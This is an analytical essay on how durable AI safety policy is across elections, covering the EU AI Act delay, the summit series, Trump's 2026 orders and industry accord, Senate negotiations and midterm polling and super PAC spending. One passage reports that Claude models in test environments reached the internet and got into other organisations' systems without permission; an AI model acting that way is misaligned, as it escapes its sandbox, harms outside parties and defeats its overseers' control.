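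The European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. They postponed most rules on high-risk uses, due that August, until December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. The same deal banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, so reopening the act also let its supporters strengthen it.

It is hard to say how much the US government contributed to the delay. European industry wanted it for its own reasons, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The 2024 European election had also moved Parliament to the right. Requiring many players to agree prevents a sudden reversal unless most of them change their minds together.

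The duties on the most capable models, which matter most for AI safety, took effect on schedule. Member states cannot weaken these duties by underfunding their regulators, as they can with much of the act, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and it could enforce the rules less strictly against American developers in return for lower tariffs, without amending the act.

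The act is still the strongest backstop, because it carries large fines and is protected from any single election. But it covers only models that companies put on the European market, so, like a British testing law, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1. If the US government kept the most dangerous models in the country, European officials would have little power over them.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

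The summits that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced no binding law. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should study the risks together. They also commissioned an international scientific report, which has since appeared in two full editions.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies committed to more than they had at the first. Sixteen developers promised to publish safety frameworks defining what level of risk is intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. There was no penalty for breaking the promise. SB 53 has since made a published framework compulsory for the largest developers, which was surely easier because most of them had already written one. The promise may be the most durable result of the summits, and it lasted because a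 state legislature put part of it into law.

In Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, and his administration stayed in it. Its members have worked on common methods for testing models. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as Britain and the United States had already done in the names of their own institutes. The network has no power to obtain models. When the White House asked companies in September 2026 not to share new models with UK AISI, Britain had no right as a member to object.

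The change of president was most visible at the Paris summit in February 2025. Vance, three weeks into office, warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He criticised the EU's digital rules and said American AI would remain the world's standard. About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain's new Labour government said the text did not deal well enough with national security or offer enough clarity on global governance.

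The United States did sign the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, along with more than 80 other countries. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same event that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions were compatible because the declaration was voluntary and focused on access to AI and its economic benefits. The United States had returned to a less demanding process, so counting signatures would overstate the recovery since the Paris summit.

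### The Manchester Compact and the lesson of the Paris climate agreement

Burnham wants the next agreement to deal directly with control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover the four principles he presented in November, including human control and independent verification.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek a Manchester Compact, because its members include the United States, China and the EU, and nearly all frontier developers are based in member countries. But its declarations are not binding, and an important member can stay away. South Africa secured a declaration from its G20 summit in November 2025 even though the United States boycotted the meeting. A Manchester Compact without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies.

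If Trump did sign, his successor could reverse the decision in 2029. The clearest precedent is American membership of the Paris climate agreement, in which countries set their own targets for cutting emissions. Barack Obama joined in 2016 without a Senate vote, and every president since has reversed his predecessor's decision on membership.

| President | Decision | Took effect | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
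| Trump | Announced withdrawal, 1 June 2017 | 4 November 2020 | 3 years and 5 months |
| Biden | Rejoined, 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 | 30 days |
| Trump | Ordered withdrawal, 20 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | About a year |

The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement was slow because the agreement barred countries from giving notice in its first three years and then required a year's wait. As a result, the United States was outside for only 107 days before Biden brought it back. An AI agreement could include a similar delay. If leaving took four years and a president gave notice on the first day in office, the country would still be a member at the end of the term, and a successor could cancel the notice.

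A country can remain in an international agreement while its government abandons the policies meant to carry it out. Trump began dismantling Obama's climate rules in 2017, while the United States was still in the Paris Agreement, which let each country choose its own target and had no penalty for missing it. Similarly, if an AI agreement had a long notice period for withdrawal but no domestic law backing it, a government could stop testing models while the country was still obliged to attend meetings.

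Senate approval would protect an international agreement less than it might seem. The Senate approved the 1992 UN climate convention, which underlies the Paris agreement, but in January 2026 Trump ordered a withdrawal from that too. Although a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, presidents have usually left treaties without asking it. Domestic statutes offer better protection, but a later Congress can weaken them, as a Republican Congress did in 2025 when it cut back many of the clean-energy subsidies in Biden's 2022 climate law.

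The precedent is more encouraging about how other countries and US states respond. No other country followed the United States out of the Paris agreement in 2020, and California, New York and Washington state founded an alliance of states committed to its goals on the day Trump announced the first withdrawal. This is less reassuring for AI. Every country produces emissions, so the remaining members could still reduce most of them, but a handful of companies in two countries build most frontier models. The Manchester Compact will therefore protect little after a change of president unless Congress or the states make its promises legally binding on those companies.

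## Policy reversals under the same government

In July 2025 the Trump administration promised to remove rules that slowed AI companies. By the end of September 2026 it had asked those companies for access to new models before release, forced two models out of public access and signed a safety accord with six companies. Trump was president throughout, and his party held both chambers of Congress, so a change of government can't explain the difference. Some policy changes that seem to result from elections may therefore come from events that happened at about the same time.

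### From the AI Action Plan to the June order

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was the administration's first broad statement of AI policy. Its three pillars were faster innovation, more infrastructure and American leadership in AI diplomacy, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that the plan called for removing "onerous regulations". The plan was consistent with Vance's speech in Paris five months earlier. It only made recommendations to federal agencies, so it imposed no duties on companies and gave the government no new power to block a model.

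The 2025 AI Action Plan did, however, recommend that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, which made the later policy reversal less surprising.

In spring 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and the company said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported that Mythos helped inspire a first draft of an executive order on AI safety. Trump then backed away from the draft. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, wrote that Trump postponed the signing ceremony because of his own concerns about the policy, while Defense One (2026) attributed the retreat to industry complaints of overregulation. Both explanations can be true, since companies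 may have been the source of his concerns.

Trump signed a weaker version less than two weeks later, on 2 June. Under an early outline, companies would have been asked for 90 days' access to a model before its public release. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes only the voluntary review of up to 30 days.

In the review, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, runs a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies, give the government access to it and help choose which partners see it first. A model that could help someone engineer a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside this definition. Biden's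 order 14110 would have applied to such a model if its developer had used enough computing power to train it.

The order rules out mandatory licensing only in its section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. The administration could therefore still use export controls against two of Anthropic's models that month.

### The August framework and the September accord

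The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. They had finalised it by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and planned to discuss it with companies the next day. The official who confirmed this would not describe the contents, and the administration did not publish them, so outsiders could not tell what was supposed to happen if a model did badly in a test. Secrecy also makes the framework easier to abandon, because a later government could stop using it without outsiders noticing for some time.

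On 29 September Trump signed another order and, separately, an accord with the industry. The order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), but it does not regulate AI.

The accord matters more. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it with Trump. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording, which commits each company to four layers of control:

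1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

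The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new regulatory requirements. A company could ignore it without breaking the law, and the government gained no power to stop a release.

The cause is fairly clear in this case. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed test incidents. The first layer's passage on hacking addresses this problem. The companies also had a reason to sign, because senators were discussing compulsory rules at the time.

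| Date | Step | What companies had to do | What the government could block under it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Nothing | Nothing | Trump's existing programme |
| 2 June 2026 | Order on frontier models | Nothing; access of up to 30 days was voluntary | Nothing, though export controls remained available | Mythos |
| August 2026 | Review framework | Nothing, as the framework was voluntary | Unknown, as it was unpublished | Deadline in the June order |
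| 29 September 2026 | Order on terminology | Nothing | Nothing | Trump's preference for the new term |
| 29 September 2026 | Industry accord | Keep a voluntary promise on controls and audits | Nothing | Incidents in which models hacked other systems |

### Whether the policy really reversed

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Cameron called the June order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a more cautious stance in both that order and a national security memorandum four days later. By contrast, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) noted that the order compelled no company to share anything and let the White House put off a decision about rules for the most advanced models.

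The Democratic senator Brian Schatz had similar doubts about the accord. He asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market listings in history would put safety before their share price, as Roll Call reported in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Asked a similar question, Trump said the executives were "outstanding people". Vance's stated view had hardly changed since Paris. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that he was still praising cooperation with companies over regulation that day.

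The sceptics are right about the documents, all of which either ruled out compulsion or left it for later, but the administration's conduct changed more. It used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, asked companies in September to keep new models from British testers, and after the accord gave developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors. By late 2026, an American company releasing a model had to worry about Washington's reaction, which had been a minor concern in mid-2025.

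That is a real reversal, but the law does little to secure it. A successor who disliked it would have almost nothing to repeal and could just stop asking. The accord is much like the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in July 2023 in this respect.

### What Coxon's resignation changed in the Senate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he had quit to warn the public about AI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current employees backed him. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action.

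A law seemed close for a few days. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. Negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that they were also considering letting the government block the release of some models, with a role for the federal courts. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) described another idea, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. Any of these measures would have gone further than what Trump signed that month.

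The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing together Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, who had been far apart on AI. This is doubtful, because senators rarely agree on the outline of a complicated bill in two or three days. A second article by Gold (2026), *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, also describes the bill on 11 September as what "remains" the most likely route to a law that year, which suggests the talks were already under way. Coxon's post more likely brought attention and urgency to an existing negotiation.

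The negotiators still disagreed. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. That same day, the Democrat Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill would have required developers to give a new safety board access to models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected. Roll Call reports that he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he also wanted a federal law to address the "patchwork" of state laws. He had held that view about state laws since long before Coxon became known.

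There was also little time to pass a law. Solender noted that the House had four working days left before the election, and that its Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence". Many Democrats were already talking about AI as a task for 2027. The September alarm may have contributed to the tougher bills that appeared in November and December, but the Democrats had won an election in between, so it is hard to say how much.

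### Burnham's change of position

Andy Burnham changed course much faster. Early on he doubted that Britain needed an AI minister in the cabinet. By 30 November, after a cyberattack on a government department, he was calling for international agreement that humans must keep control of AI. The AI minister now sits in the cabinet.

Burnham credited his change of mind to UK AISI's advice and his talks with companies and other leaders. A new prime minister also learns a great deal in four months, and Britain's coming G20 presidency gave him an opportunity to raise the issue. The attack may have affected the timing of his call more than his views. The call was an appeal to other governments and gave British ministers no power to obtain a model or block one.

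### Kingdon's policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of such sudden movement, based largely on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the 1970s. He described three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or crisis. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone powerful wants them. The politics stream includes the public mood, pressure from organised groups and turnover in government.

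A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and favourable politics come together. Usually someone has to connect them, by presenting a favourite proposal as the answer to a problem that has suddenly started to worry people. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur. Windows close when the crisis fades, the people in power change, or officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

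The June order fits this account well:

1. Mythos supplied the problem. Federal officials had known for years that AI might help hackers, but here was a model whose own developer would not release it.
2. The proposal already existed. Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving the government early access to models since 2024, and the AI Action Plan had endorsed testing with developers. Officials had to extend an arrangement more than invent one.
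3. The politics were missing in May. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* describes months of argument inside the administration between those who wanted to get ahead of AI's disruptive effects and those who wanted a light touch. Companies complained, and Trump put off the signing.
4. Officials then changed the proposal to suit the politics. The June text demanded less oversight than the one Trump had dropped, and he signed it.

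Mythos was just as dangerous in May as in June, so the danger alone did not produce the order. The order also required a proposal weak enough for this president to accept. It is unclear from the public record who acted as the policy entrepreneur.

Kingdon's point about how policy windows close may apply to the September accord. On the day of the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' principles but committed to no legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". If enough politicians agreed with Sacks, the voluntary promise may have reduced the pressure for a law, although the accord's text says that one may eventually make sense.

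Kingdon's account is easy to apply in hindsight, because once a government has acted, one can always find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics. It would be more convincing if someone identified these three conditions in advance and used them to predict which proposals would pass. The account also does not settle whether events or leaders matter more, because a change of president can itself open a policy window.

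### Events or leaders

One explanation for these reversals is that events can push any government to change policy. Even a president who wants no regulation will react when an AI model starts breaking into other people's computers. A competing explanation is that leaders choose how to respond, so the same incident leads to a promise under one president and a licence requirement under another.

Trump's policy changed while he stayed in office, which is good evidence that events matter, but his record can't show how much leaders matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strictness of AI policy runs from 0 to 10 and that Mythos and the later incidents moved Trump from 1 to 3. That move is compatible with at least three responses from a different president who started at 4. If that president would have moved to 6, events and leaders both mattered, and the gap between the two presidents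 stayed at 3. If that president would have stayed at 4, events narrowed the gap to 1. If that president would have moved to 9, events widened the gap to 6 and made the choice of president more important than before.

Separating the effect of an event from the effect of the leaders in office requires comparing different governments that faced the same event. Germany and Britain responded differently to the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors in 2010, reversing an earlier government's decision to phase them out. Within days of the accident she took the oldest ones offline, and by that summer parliament had voted to close them all by 2022. David Cameron's government in Britain, also led by conservatives, ordered a safety review and went on planning new reactors. The accident clearly did not dictate a policy,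 but the leaders may not explain the difference either. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had only just abandoned its phase-out plan, so another chancellor might well have done what Merkel did.

It is also hard to separate a leader's beliefs from his country's position when comparing Trump with Burnham. Both faced the same generation of models in autumn 2026. Trump settled for audits that the companies would arrange themselves, while Burnham wanted independent verification under an international agreement. But nearly all the companies are American, so Trump could put pressure on them directly, and Burnham needed other countries' help whatever he believed. Neither responded to the incidents with a domestic law, although Burnham had a large majority.

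Events in Washington on 29 September allow a closer comparison, because the country, the companies and the incidents were the same. Trump accepted a voluntary accord, while Warner and Schatz tried to pass compulsory access and enforceable standards. This suggests that a Democratic president would have asked for more. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the parties, since senators in opposition can propose strict rules without bargaining with the industry or answering for the results. Party also doesn't fully explain the difference, since the Republican Josh Hawley called the same day for mandatory testing of models before release, which was much closer to Warner's position than to Trump's.

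The evidence so far fits a pattern in which events largely determine when a government acts and leaders have more influence over what it does. But this evidence covers only a few months of one administration, and a worse incident could also limit leaders' choice of policy. After a disaster that killed thousands of people, even a president who disliked regulation might be unable to defend a voluntary accord.

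Laws already in force also make the leader's reaction matter less. In the summer of 2026, developers covered by the Californian or European rules had to report any incident that met the legal definition, regardless of who was in office or what they thought of AI safety.

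## Public opinion, campaigns and elections

A leader who doesn't care about AI safety may still care about losing votes, so public pressure can influence a government even where no law binds it. A sympathetic leader can sign an order or fund an institute, but has little control over what a successor does. Campaign groups can outlast that leader's term and continue to press the successor.

Advocacy groups can change what voters want, or make politicians afraid to oppose safety rules. They can also supply draft bills and trained staff, and defend a policy once it exists. Their clearest success so far was in defending state AI laws. In mid-2025, 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and many child-safety groups objected to a proposed moratorium on those laws, and the Senate then removed it.

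Running candidates who support AI regulation has also begun to work. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* described how Scott Wiener, who sponsored California's frontier AI law, and Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's, entered races for the US House. Wiener won his race. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians by December 2025 to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, but the government still hasn't introduced a bill.

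### Support for rules and the priority voters give them

Large majorities in Britain and the United States want rules for AI, but few voters put AI ahead of other problems. Some of the support comes from questions that mentioned no drawbacks to regulation, including those in YouGov's British poll for ControlAI and a British survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. Gallup told Americans that safety rules might slow AI development, and 80% still wanted them.

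*The Centre Cannot Hold* (Weir and Cridland, 2026) reports Pew's June 2026 finding that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But the figure had already reached 52% in 2023. Concern jumped in the year after ChatGPT's release and has hardly moved since, so the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 probably did little to cause it.

Far fewer voters pick AI when they have to choose one issue. In October 2026, NBC News found that 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that the Republican polling firm Cygnal found after the election that AI had driven 1% of votes. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies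 and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

| Poll | Sample | Question, paraphrased | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, October–November 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | What would make you more comfortable with AI? | 72% chose laws and regulation |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should developers have to prove that their systems are safe before release? | 87% yes |
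| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| Pew, June 2026 | US adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% concerned, 9% excited |
| NBC News, October 2026 | US voters | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centres |
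| Cygnal, November 2026 | US voters | What drove your vote? | 1% AI |

There is less evidence on how high a priority AI is for the British public. The research firm Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Britain, about their top concerns for the next five years. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third named AI development, more than named immigration or energy security. Respondents could apparently name several concerns, and the figure combines all 15 countries.

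### How much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms

*AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that 56% of voters in an NBC News exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Larger shares cited corruption in government, the cost of living and the Iran war, among other issues. Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) both describe the exit-poll item as "AI data centers", so the 56% may include many voters with no view on frontier models.

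The 56% is compatible with the 3% and the 1% because voters in the exit poll could call several issues major. The 56% shows that the subject had reached most voters, which was not true in 2024, but not that it changed many people's votes.

Local ballot measures give better evidence, since people voted on the issue itself. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that more than 30 measures restricting data centres had passed. The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia gave a lower count in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. They also rejected 13 measures that favoured data centres, so opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 contests.

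These 41 contests are not nationally representative. Ohio had 21 of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and such measures usually reach the ballot where a local dispute already exists. Still, a Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, so the results probably reflect more than local disputes.

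### What the political committees bought

A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections. Of this, committees that favoured stricter rules spent $44.4 million and those that favoured lighter rules spent $27.9 million. British law caps outside groups' election spending far below these amounts.

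| Committee | Main backers or leaders | Aim | General-election record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost the three competitive races it picked; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its staff | Binding rules with support from both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
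| Tomorrow Together | A former official of Kamala Harris's campaign, among others | Rules for AI and data centres | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All five candidates it opposed lost |

The AI super PAC Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its largest spending in a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million in support of the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

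A committee's win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because the committee can choose races that its side will win anyway. Leading the Future and Public First wanted opposite things, yet CNBC reported that almost all the candidates each supported won their primaries. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Molly White (2026) separated safe races from competitive ones for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

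The size of the Democratic victory also makes it harder to tell whether Tomorrow Together affected the results. All six of its targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. If each target already had an 80% chance of losing, and the races were independent, all six would have lost about 26% of the time (0.8⁶) without any help from the committee. The races were not independent, since the same national mood affected all of them, so the chance of all six losing would have been higher.

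Among the candidates Public First backed, Gage lists four Democrats who won and five Republicans, four of whom lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First backed the Republican and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won. Party explains these results better than either money or AI policy does. Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, is an exception because he lost despite his party's good year, but one race is weak evidence.

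*Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* makes a similar mistake about the issue itself. Newsweek (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records favourable to rapid AI adoption. That would be informative only if Republicans who kept comparable seats were less likely to have such records. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, though this may be because their Republican opponents had also turned against data centres.

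The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign advertising and contact with voters in American general elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice was zero. They did find effects in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters can't simply follow their party.

The most expensive AI contest was Bores's primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million on it, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. A campaigner for AI rules told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a representative who opposed regulation.

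Spending can still affect policy by frightening politicians, even if it changes few votes. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress depended on members' fear of it, and that the results have reduced that fear. Hashim expects the same to happen with the AI industry's committees. Members will act on what they believe made their colleagues lose their seats, whether or not they are right. But a fear based on one lopsided election could disappear after a closer one in 2028.

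### Opposition to data centres and support for safety rules

Voters who want to stop a data centre mostly worry about electricity prices, water, noise and land. A local ban does not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities, and the developer may build elsewhere. A national shortage of computing power, however, could slow the training of frontier models. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity.

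People can also support both safety rules and data centres. Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, said "Data centers will be built" (Stanciuc 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). Construction unions want the work of building them, so a safety campaign that depended on opposition to data centres would lose such allies.

The two causes overlap, since some people oppose a data centre partly because they distrust AI and the companies behind it. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, thinks these broader anxieties influenced how people saw the data centres. Safety campaigners could recruit some of these people, but the ballot results don't show how many.

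### Working when governments are uninterested

Whittlestone argues that policy work should continue when governments lose interest in AI safety. She says some of this work should try to restore their interest, either by giving decision-makers better information or by raising public concern so that voters pressure them. She concedes that this works only if important groups would care more once they knew more.

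Whittlestone also recommends policies that reduce AI risks while serving a goal the government already has. A government that cares about growth might fund AI for vaccine development, which would also help against engineered pathogens. One that cares about security might pay for staff who can test models, or for plans to handle an AI-assisted cyberattack. She insists that the benefit to the other goal must be real. The rest of the work is preparing for interest to return, which she thought an AI incident might cause.

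Events have supported much of this. Mythos and the later hacking incidents revived interest, and the Trump administration then built on existing testing arrangements. However, CAISI's turn towards Chinese models shows the drawback of serving another goal.

The opposing view is that campaigners should concentrate on elections and a few insiders because these matter so much. Hashim writes that people's votes in 2026 will decide what happens to AI, even though the issue did not determine how they voted. He now expects Congress to pass, within months, a stronger law than the original FRONTIER Act. On this view, years of work under a hostile Congress may achieve less than one change of majority. The White House's short-lived request to keep new models from British testers showed that insiders can be just as important.

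Hashim shows that elections matter for AI policy, but not that AI campaigners can change who wins them. If corruption and living costs largely decided the midterms, the Democrats would have won without AI money, and the campaigners mainly helped by having proposals ready for the winners. The case for electoral work is stronger in primaries, where an extra advertisement seems more likely to matter and the winner of a safe seat may stay for decades. Insiders can achieve a lot quickly, but most lose their access when their leader leaves office. Henry de Zoete, who has worked under both Sunak and Burnham, is an exception.

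### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs explained in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) why public interest in a problem often fades before anyone solves it. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. Experts know about a serious problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. Some event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
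3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or frightened by the problem, and another issue often replaces it.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, though more than it got before the cycle began.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to follow this path if most people did not suffer from it directly, its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it did not stay exciting. The risk of an AI catastrophe fits these conditions well. Most people have not been harmed by it, AI companies and their customers benefit from fast development, and warnings become familiar. The weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation resembled Downs's second and third stages, as alarm gave way to disagreement.

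Public concern about AI's effects on jobs and electricity bills is less likely to fade, because people who lose work or pay more each month have a continuing reason to care. Public attention to AI in general will therefore probably last longer than attention to its most extreme risks. New incidents could renew attention at any time, and AI is advancing fast enough to make them likely.

Downs also observed that the agencies and programmes governments create at the height of public interest usually survive its decline. The US created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, near a peak in public concern about pollution, and the agency still exists. Lewis's figures on how many agencies governments close suggest that Downs was too optimistic about how often agencies survive. Even so, his argument supports using a period of alarm to set up a permanent agency or programme rather than only to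 raise more alarm.

### Whether AI safety becomes one party's cause

A policy that only one party supports is in danger whenever the other party wins. American environmental policy has become much more partisan since 1970, when the Senate passed the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to 0. No Republican in either chamber voted for Biden's 2022 climate law, and a Republican Congress later weakened it.

AI safety has not sharply divided the parties. Newsweek scored every member of Congress on AI and found that the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres. Republican voters are less supportive of data centres than their representatives are. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new one in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

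Campaign money could widen the partisan division. By late October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats (Rouhandeh 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Gage links this pattern to a disagreement over strategy. The people behind Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry, while Public First wants both parties to own the issue. The first, populist strategy looks better after November, because most of the Republicans Public First supported lost. But it may make safety policy less durable, since a Republican who expects attacks whatever he does has little reason to support a safety law.

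Each party has its own reasons to support AI safety policy. Republicans can present it as a way to protect national security by keeping dangerous abilities away from China and terrorists, and as a way to protect families, workers and local communities from large technology companies. Their main objections are that regulation slows American companies in competition with China and protects the biggest developers from smaller rivals. Democrats more often argue that companies should not be free to impose risks on everyone else, and that government should protect consumers and workers and hold developers liable. Some Democrats also worry about losing investment and construction jobs.

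Arguments about security and arguments about corporate power can lead to the same rule, as in Hawley and Blumenthal's joint bill, but they can also lead to different ones. Security arguments tend to support secret tests and close cooperation with companies, while arguments about corporate power support publication and independent audits.

The candidates for president in 2028 are not settled, but several people whom commentators often mention have a record on AI:

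| Possible candidate | Party | Record |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | Republican | Warned in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry; still preferred cooperation with companies in September 2026 |
| Josh Hawley | Republican | Called for mandatory testing of models before release |
| Gavin Newsom | Democrat | As governor of California, vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 |
| JB Pritzker | Democrat | Governor of Illinois when it adopted its frontier AI law |
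| Josh Shapiro | Democrat | As governor of Pennsylvania, became more sceptical of data centres before his re-election in 2026 |
| Pete Buttigieg | Democrat | Wrote in 2025 that the country was underreacting to AI |

Vance's position is more complicated than his speeches suggest. In 2024 the AI Safety Newsletter reported that he had accused big technology companies of exaggerating AI's risks to get rules that would stifle competition, but had also praised Lina Khan, Biden's head of the Federal Trade Commission. A president with those views might accept rules that applied only to the largest developers.

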